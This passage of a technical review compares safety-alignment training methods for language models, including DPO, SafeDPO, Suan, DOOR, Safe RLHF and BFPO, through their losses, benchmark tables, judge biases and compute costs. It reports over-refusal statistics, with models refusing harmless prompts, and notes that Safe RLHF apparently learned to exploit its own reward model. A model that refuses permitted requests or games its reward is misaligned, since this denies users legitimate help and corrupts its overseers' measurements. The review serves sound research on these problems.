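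Cherednichenko and Klypa measured the likelihood of preferred responses in Gemma-2 during safety training. Under both DPO and SafeDPO, these responses became much less likely than they were under the reference model. The measurement covers one of the eight models they trained. A decline isn't always bad, because the "safer" response in a pair may itself be unsafe, in which case a developer should want both responses to become less likely. It is a problem when the preferred response is a good refusal and the lost probability shifts to harmful text outside the dataset.

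Their method, Suan, deliberately abandons the derivation from reinforcement learning. They give three reasons. Training rarely converges in practice, so the gradient along the way matters more than the theoretical optimum. The regularization built into DPO-style losses has different minimizers from the true KL penalty. And some guarantees assume that the reference policy generated the data, which is seldom true. They therefore chose the gradients first and worked backwards to a loss:

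$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} + \tau\right) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\!\left(\frac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right).$$

The first term depends on the policy's own odds, with no reference model. Adding τ to the log odds weakens training updates sooner, whereas SafeDPO's margin has the opposite effect. At the recommended τ = 1, a pair has a gradient weight of 0.27 when both responses are equally likely and 0.05 when the winner is seven times as likely as the loser.

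The second term keeps the probability of each recorded response near its reference value. Its gradient coefficient is $\beta\left(\sigma(\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})) - \tfrac12\right)$. When the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model, the coefficient is negative and the update raises the response's probability. DPO has no such correction because its loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses.

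Suan's optimum is the point where the two forces are equal. Suppose the reference policy gives both responses the same small probability, one of them always wins, and the model can adjust each probability separately. At the recommended β = 0.1, the winner ends up 3.6 times as likely as before and the loser 3.6 times less likely, so the winner is about 13 times as likely as the loser. DPO's optimal gap for this pair would be infinite.

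The coefficient of the second term cannot exceed β/2, or 0.05, so even if the reference policy strongly favours the loser, the terms balance only once the winner is at least seven times as likely as the loser. Suan therefore has the property that Yang and colleagues wanted from CPO, at least for consistent labels and a flexible model. However, it does not correspond to any stated reward or safety constraint, and unsafe responses keep some probability that SafeDPO's optimum would remove. This is consistent with the benchmark results, where Suan is less safe than SafeDPO but makes far fewer needless refusals.

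Suan only partly solves the coverage problem. It would catch policy B, because both recorded responses have fallen well below their reference probabilities. But for a real prompt, two recorded responses are a tiny fraction of what the model could write, and keeping their probabilities near the reference does little to constrain the rest.

### Why DPO learns refusals slowly

Safety training usually aims to make the model refuse or redirect, not merely avoid one harmful text. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's gradient is poorly suited to this. The gradient term that raises the refusal's probability is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which shrinks as the gap $h$ grows, even if the gap comes entirely from suppressing the harmful response. Suppose a refusal starts at 5% and stays there while the harmful response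 becomes $e^{30}$ times less likely. At β = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.047, so training on this pair nearly stops while the model still gives that refusal only 5% of the time.

The same analysis explains why DPO doesn't push down the logits of unseen responses. Raising the log probability of one response normally lowers the logits of all the others a little. DPO's gradient raises the winner's log probability and lowers the loser's, so their effects on unseen responses cancel. The analysis treats a response as a single token, so it describes the direction of the effect better than its size.

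Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR) uses a loss with two parts. The first trains the model to imitate the refusal, and its weight doesn't shrink as the gap between the two responses grows. The second lowers the probability of the harmful response relative to the reference model, and its weight shrinks as that response becomes rare. The training code also places the first few tokens of a harmful response after the prompt and keeps a refusal as the target, so the model learns to stop partway through a harmful response. A weighted version of DOOR gives more weight to tokens that a DPO-trained model finds more probable than the reference does, such as those that begin an apology.

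Like Suan, DOOR does not recover the reinforcement-learning solution. Imitation has no KL penalty, and its optimum reproduces the recorded refusals regardless of their reward. DOOR therefore adds an imitation loss on harmless instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. Imitating refusals suits prompts that should always be refused, but it suits the expected-cost problem badly because the loss does not include graded costs.

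Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, look for the cause of the problem in differences between the two responses in a pair. They measure the mutual information between prompt and response, which is how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the response, averaged over tokens. They treat this as a sign of how well the model understands the response. In 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the two responses often had very different values, and on unsafe prompts the preferred response tended to have the higher one.

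They then split the pairs at the median difference and ran DPO on each half. The more unequal half produced larger reward margins in training but worse models, which suggests overfitting. When trained on the more balanced half, Mistral-7B scored 1.28% higher on StrongReject, a jailbreak benchmark, and 4% higher on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. But the two halves may have differed in length or difficulty, so the experiment doesn't isolate understanding as the cause.

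Their method, B-DPO, multiplies the two log ratios inside the DPO loss by different weights:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\lambda_w\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\lambda_l\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

The response with more mutual information gets the smaller weight. Unequal weights break the key step in the derivation of DPO, because the normalizing term $\log Z(x)$ cancels only when the weights are equal.

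Unequal weights can also encourage likelihood displacement. If the preferred response has three times the mutual information of the other, proportional weighting gives $\lambda_w = 0.5$ and $\lambda_l = 1.5$. Lowering both log ratios by 1 then raises the quantity inside the sigmoid by β, so the loss improves when both responses become less likely by the same factor. By the paper's measurements, preferred responses more often have the higher mutual information on unsafe prompts. B-DPO's reported safety gains may be real, but the theory of DPO doesn't explain them.

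### How reinforcement learning misses its own solution

Reinforcement learning optimizes a learned reward, and errors in that reward can be large where the data look most certain. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows how the Bradley-Terry model amplifies small errors. Suppose no annotator has compared two safe responses, A and C, but nearly everyone prefers each of them to a harmful response, B. The model infers the preference between A and C from their comparisons with B. If it learns that A beats B 99.99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time, it predicts that A beats C 99.5% of the time. If it instead learns that A beats B 98.01% of the time, that prediction falls to 50.1%.

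An error of two percentage points thus determines whether the policy strongly favours one safe response over another or treats the two as equal. Comparisons between safe and harmful responses are often this lopsided. DPO's implicit reward follows the same model and so has the same weakness, which means this error gives neither route an advantage.

The multiplier λ adds an error that supervised methods with a fixed weight avoid. Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from noisy samples, and the deployed policy depends on what happened near the end of training. In the earlier three-response example with β = 0.1, an error of about 10% in λ was enough to double or halve the share of unsafe answers.

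Stopping early is also a particular problem for rare responses, because a policy learns from a response only after generating it. If a good refusal has a probability of one in a million, a run that samples 100,000 responses to that prompt has a 9.5% chance of producing it at least once. The theoretical optimum raises that refusal's probability whether or not it is sampled, because the formula covers every response the reference policy can produce. A supervised dataset can include the refusal, so the model can learn from it without generating it first.

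### When sampling from the current model helps

Reinforcement learning and DPO start from the same human judgements, and generating more text adds no new ones, so the benefit of sampling must come from how the method uses them. Song and colleagues assume a perfectly optimized policy, and the advantage they prove comes from the KL penalty on that policy's responses and from a bounded reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) instead attributes the benefit to exploration, because a policy that generates its own data can discover good responses missing from the dataset. This can happen, but Song and colleagues don't prove it, and KL-regularized training can't discover a response that the reference policy never gives.

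Sampling should therefore help most when the policy has moved to responses that the dataset doesn't cover and the developer has a way to judge them. HyPO measures only their distance from the reference policy. Iterative DPO, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes as a way to turn DPO into an online algorithm, collects new preferences between the current policy's responses and trains on them.

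A safe version of iterative DPO needs both a helpfulness ranking and safety labels for the new responses. BFPO's experiment on a finished chat model was one such round, with a classifier and a ranking model in place of annotators. SafeDPO could work the same way, and its loss would then include newly generated unsafe responses. Classifier errors would also affect the loss, much as a cost model's errors affect Safe RLHF.

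SafeDPO learns about safety only from pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe response, and these mixed pairs also become scarcer as training makes the policy safer. If half of a policy's responses to a prompt are unsafe, half of all random pairs are mixed. If 1% are unsafe, only about 2% of pairs are mixed. A developer would then have to generate about 50 pairs to get one mixed pair, or keep unsafe responses from earlier rounds and pair them with new safe ones.

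## What the comparative experiments show

The papers that introduced BFPO, SafeDPO and BSO all compare their methods with some form of reinforcement learning. All three train on PKU-SafeRLHF, but their starting models, baselines and judges differ, so their scores can't be compared across papers. The SafeDPO paper comes closest to a controlled test, because it trains SafeDPO and Safe RLHF from the same fine-tuned model and publishes the exact scores.

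### SafeDPO against Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on a 30,000-pair subset of PKU-SafeRLHF. The fine-tuned model was the starting point and reference policy for Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and several versions of DPO. For SACPO and its weight-averaged variant P-SACPO, they used the published models. Each model answered about 800 test prompts once. GPT-4 scored the answers, as did a reward model and a cost model from the group that created the dataset. The reward model's scores are rescaled so that the starting model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness labels scores 10.

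| Method | Harmless, cost model | Harmless, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, reward model | Helpfulness, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0 | 4.25 |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10 | 4.32 |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.52 | 6.69 |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.23 | 7.68 |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.80 | 7.59 |
| P-SACPO | 85.5% | 94.1% | 3.88 | 7.69 |
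| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 4.61 | 8.14 |

The cost model classified SafeDPO's response as safe and Safe RLHF's as unsafe on 72 prompts, and the reverse on 9, a split too lopsided to be chance. Safe RLHF also varied more between training runs. Over three random seeds, its average cost was −2.66 with a standard error of 0.63, compared with −6.23 and 0.13 for SafeDPO. But both averages are below zero, and Safe RLHF is designed only to keep the average cost below a limit, so SafeDPO's lower cost doesn't mean that Safe RLHF failed to do this.

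Human raters found almost no difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. Five annotators judged two answers from each model to each of 100 test questions. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9% helpful, against 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. The safety gap of 1.1 percentage points is about two answers out of 200 per method, and two equally safe methods would show a gap at least that large about two-thirds of the time. These ratings support the claim that SafeDPO matched Safe RLHF here, but not that it was safer.

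The comparison may also understate how well Safe RLHF can perform. Kim and colleagues used the official code and published settings, except that they set the batch size to 8 to avoid running out of memory. They didn't try a range of cost limits either. A stricter limit should have made Safe RLHF safer but probably less helpful, and one result per method isn't enough to tell which has the better trade-off.

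MoCAN and PeCAN, the one-shot methods that find a multiplier before training, were tested at several values of the weight λ. At λ = 3.2, 90.6% of PeCAN's responses were harmless, but its helpfulness was only 0.61. At λ = 0.15, 48.4% were harmless and helpfulness was 5.35. MoCAN's highest share of harmless responses was 49.8%, at λ = 2, the largest value tried, and the share was still rising at that point. Both methods started from Alpaca-7B without the extra fine-tuning, so this comparison is looser than the one with Safe RLHF.

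*BSO* also includes Safe RLHF as a baseline, on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. Judged by the same reward and cost models, BSO beat Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and its lead was larger on the smaller Qwen model. BSO also ranked first on both measures for the Llama model when DeepSeek-V4 was the judge. I would put limited weight on these results because the paper shows the scores only as points on graphs, without repeated runs.

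*BSO* also tuned its penalty on the Qwen model but reports no comparable tuning for the other methods. Even with the best setting, its model was only slightly more harmless than SafeDPO's.

### The baselines in BFPO's experiment

Zhang and colleagues compared their main Mistral-7B run with other ways of training the same base model on their helpfulness data, their safety data or a mixture of the two. For DPO and IPO on the mixed data, the preferred response was the safer one in a safety pair and the more helpful one in a helpfulness pair. Their reinforcement-learning baseline, MORL, used PPO. The scores are the same ones as in BFPO's ablations.

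| Training | Helpfulness | Generative safety | Discriminative safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.94 | 59.05 |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91 | 56.42 |
| DPO, mixed data | 14.71 | 39.71 | 58.35 |
| IPO, mixed data | 13.15 | 89.76 | 58.41 |
| Reinforcement learning (MORL) | 10.83 | 64.88 | 58.54 |
| BFPO, mixed data | 13.33 | 95.24 | 59.09 |

BFPO's 30-point lead over MORL, the reinforcement-learning baseline, is weak evidence about Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF trains a reward model and a cost model for the task, whereas MORL relied entirely on scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model not trained for this purpose. MORL's results are nearly the same as those of DPO trained on helpfulness data alone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ArmoRM gave good and bad responses scores too similar to learn from. If so, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning fails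 with an uninformative reward, as any version of it would.

The comparison with IPO is more informative because both methods use a squared loss and differ mainly in their targets. BFPO scores 5.5 points higher on generative safety, with almost equal helpfulness. But BFPO's safety score also changed by an unexplained 5.5 points when the shift α went from 0 to 0.1, and at α = 0.1 it was lower than IPO's. BFPO's lead may be real, but one run of each method isn't enough to establish it.

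DPO's score on mixed data is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues say that training on a naive mixture favours the helpfulness data, which could account for a score close to the helpfulness-only model's 62.94, but not one 23 points below it. On AdvBench, the mixed-data model gave harmless responses only 4% of the time, compared with 20% for the helpfulness-only model, which is the public Zephyr model. Zephyr had a different fine-tuning stage, so the two runs differ in more than their preference data.

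In the follow-up experiment, which gave Zephyr further training on 1,500 harmful prompts, BFPO raised generative safety from 62.94 to 88.79, while DPO reached 74.39, IPO 72.82 and MORL 65.02. BFPO also raised helpfulness from 10.99 to 14.41. Its safety lead over IPO was 16 points, compared with 5.5 in the earlier experiment, but the classifier that supplied the safety labels for training also scored the finished models. Some of BFPO's gain could therefore come from learning that classifier's particular criteria for harm.

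Zhang and colleagues also tested two published models trained with reinforcement learning, Beaver (the model from Safe RLHF) and Llama 2. BFPO had the highest average safety score at 77.16, compared with 71.80 for Beaver and 73.80 for Llama 2. On generative safety, Llama 2 scored 96.21, slightly above BFPO, and Beaver scored 91.23. BFPO's lead over Llama 2 therefore comes entirely from the discriminative tests, where results probably depend heavily on the base model. The helpfulness scores of 13.33 for BFPO, 7.60 for Llama 2 and 1.00 for Beaver have the same problem, because only BFPO started from Mistral-7B.

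### Needless refusals

A model can score well on harmful prompts by refusing anything that looks dangerous. XSTest checks for this with 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game, alongside 200 harmful ones. Kim and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.1 as judge and counted partial refusals as refusals:

| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless responses to harmful prompts |
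|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave 31 fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF but refused 23 more harmless requests. Which model is better depends on how bad an unsafe answer is compared with a needless refusal.

Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the hard constraint, but that constraint removes only unsafe responses. An ordinary answer to a question about a video game is safe, so SafeDPO's optimal policy would keep it. More likely, the model learns to refuse from a dataset built around harmful requests and generalizes this to harmless requests with similar wording. If so, also training on harmless prompts that look dangerous should reduce the refusals without any change to the loss.

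Cherednichenko and Klypa ran a broader test, without a reinforcement-learning baseline, and found more needless refusals. They fine-tuned eight base models on general instructions before training each with DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and Suan. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the eight models. Attack success is the percentage of malicious HarmBench prompts that drew an unsafe response, and helpfulness is a judge's score from 1 to 5 on ordinary AlpacaEval instructions.

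| Method | Attack success | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

OR-Bench is another collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The DPO and SafeDPO versions of Mistral refused a prompt about how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, while the Suan version listed steps.

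IPO's results varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. It improved safety only a little on most of the eight models. On Falcon-3, for example, it cut attack success from 41.3% to 33.1%. The exception was Llama-3.1, where attack success fell from 39.1% to 9.9%.

In Cherednichenko and Klypa's test, DPO refused 25% of harmless XSTest prompts, against 4% for the harmlessness-trained DPO model in Kim and colleagues' test. The two DPO models were trained on different data. Cherednichenko and Klypa appear to have built DPO's pairs from the safety labels, with a safe response as the winner and an unsafe one as the loser. If so, their DPO baseline is close to SafeDPO without a margin, which would explain why the two methods have such similar attack success rates. They also used only 100 of XSTest's harmless prompts.

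SafeDPO's low helpfulness has a more specific cause, which is that training evidently damaged some of the models. SafeDPO cut Gemma-2's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 64.3% to 33.2%, but barely changed Qwen-3's. A damaged model may produce few harmful instructions because little of its output is usable, and Cherednichenko and Klypa treat safety scores as uninformative in such cases. They trained small adapters on compressed models at a learning rate 200 times the one Kim and colleagues used. Adapters normally need higher rates, but this one may have been too high for SafeDPO's loss.

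Suan had a tuning advantage over the other methods, which ran at default settings. Its settings were chosen on Llama-3.1 using AlpacaEval, XSTest and a set of malicious prompts, all of which are also used in the final comparison. Its balance of safety and refusals is still good on the seven models not used for tuning.

### Judges that count caution as helpfulness

In Kim and colleagues' main table, the reward model rates DPO trained on helpfulness labels as far more helpful than SafeDPO, while GPT-4 rates it as far less helpful. Both judges rated SafeDPO as more helpful than the starting model, but human raters found 86.8% of the starting model's answers helpful, compared with 49.9% of SafeDPO's.

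The example answers help explain GPT-4's scores. Asked for the best scams to take people's money, the DPO model described eight. GPT-4 gave this answer 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, depending on the judging prompt's wording. SafeDPO's answer advised against scams and suggested starting a business or freelancing, and GPT-4 gave it between 8 and 10.

These disagreements arise partly because people mean different things by "helpful". Kim and colleagues told their human raters to ignore morality and safety when judging helpfulness. Under those instructions, advice on how to hide the abuse of a pet counts as helpful, and advice on managing frustration does not. They report that the dataset's own labels often mark the second kind of answer as more helpful. A method trained on such labels is therefore optimized for a different standard of helpfulness from the one these raters were told to apply.

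GPT-4's harmlessness prompt has the opposite fault. GPT-4 is instructed to give a higher score if the response follows the user's instructions, and to look for more helpful information once a response is safe. Each score therefore partly measures the other quality, so a method that improves only helpfulness or only harmlessness can appear to improve both.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate helpfulness from safety by comparing helpfulness only where both responses were safe. GPT-5.1 rated SafeDPO more helpful than Safe RLHF in 59.7% of these comparisons. Against the model trained purely for helpfulness, it rated SafeDPO more helpful in 62.1% and less helpful in 37.5%. The filter removes the most obvious source of confusion between safety and helpfulness, but GPT-5.1's ratings may still be biased towards a cautious tone.

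The wording of the judging prompt also affects the results. Against the starting model, SafeDPO's helpfulness win rate was about 6 points higher than Safe RLHF's under two of the prompts and 24 points higher under a third. *BSO* used one of these helpfulness prompts with DeepSeek-V4, so its language-model scores probably have the same bias. Zhang and colleagues, as well as Cherednichenko and Klypa, avoid most of the problem by measuring helpfulness on ordinary instructions, where refusing is rarely the best answer.

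### Judges that share data with the methods

Kim and colleagues also scored their models with an older reward model and cost model, which closely resemble the ones Safe RLHF uses in training. Safe RLHF had the highest helpfulness under the older reward model, scoring 10 on a rescaled range from 0 to 10, compared with 1.35 for SafeDPO. Under the newer reward model, SafeDPO was slightly ahead. They conclude that Safe RLHF had learned to exploit its own reward model, and that a similar model used for evaluation gives high scores to the same exploitation.

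The results under the older cost model also include a real example of the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues describe. Safe RLHF had better average harmlessness than SafeDPO (11.8 against 7.7), but a larger share of its responses were unsafe (8.75% against 4%).

The newer models are not neutral either, because they come from the same group as the dataset, and the cost model's boundary between safe and unsafe probably follows the dataset's safety labels. SafeDPO and BSO use those labels directly to decide which response is preferred, while Safe RLHF learns from them through a separate cost model. This could explain part of the eight-point gap in harmlessness that the human raters did not find. A fairer judge would come from a different organization and use a different definition of harm.

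### Training cost

The evidence on compute is clearer. Kim and colleagues measured 1,388 seconds (23 minutes) of training for SafeDPO. Safe RLHF took almost ten hours in total, about 25 times as long, with 32,957 seconds for the policy and about 1,120 each for the reward and cost models. Generating and scoring new responses accounts for much of the difference. SafeDPO also needs only the policy and the reference model during policy training, while Safe RLHF needs those two plus a reward model, a cost model and a critic for each, six networks in all.

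Tuning increases the difference in training time. Trying ten settings would take about four hours with SafeDPO and nearly four days with Safe RLHF, even if the developer reused the same reward and cost models. Safe RLHF also has more settings to tune, including the cost limit and the multiplier's initial value and learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues claim that BFPO matches the safety of labour-intensive methods with less than 10% of the computation and human effort. Their comparison lists the amount of data, the number of training rounds (three for Beaver, six for Llama 2 and one for BFPO) and whether the developers had to search for harmful responses from their own model. It includes no measured computing time for the reinforcement-learning methods, so the 10% figure is at best an estimate. BFPO also needs less annotation partly because it reuses PKU-SafeRLHF, whose human labels came from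 the Safe RLHF project.

### Frontier systems and laboratory practice

Across five models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 95.5% and 97.9% of SafeDPO's responses were harmless, with no clear trend by size. But Kim and colleagues ran Safe RLHF only at 7 billion parameters, so the experiments can't show whether the gap between the methods grows or shrinks with size. They also trained all five models on the same dataset and took the main test prompts from it.

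Peng and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that reinforcement learning generalizes better than DPO to data unlike the training set. Kim and colleagues' only test outside the dataset was XSTest, on which SafeDPO was safer but refused more. This one benchmark of 450 short prompts can't settle whether reinforcement learning generalizes better.

The tests are also too easy to measure the failure rates that matter in a widely used product. A score of 100% on 800 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4%, or 4,000 unsafe answers per million harmful requests. People who want such answers can also rephrase and try again. Frontier systems face jailbreak attacks, reason at length before answering, and handle open-ended interaction. Cherednichenko and Klypa leave the first two to future work, and *BSO* warns that its conclusions may not carry over to the third.

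The leading laboratories publish little about how they train for safety. Cherednichenko and Klypa write that the methods behind proprietary safety controls "remain largely undisclosed", and that the companies behind them rely on several layers of protection. Meta's detailed account of Llama 2, which describes reinforcement learning on a combined reward, is an exception. For most commercial systems, an outsider who sees a refusal can't tell whether it came from a supervised loss, from reinforcement learning or from a filter outside the model.
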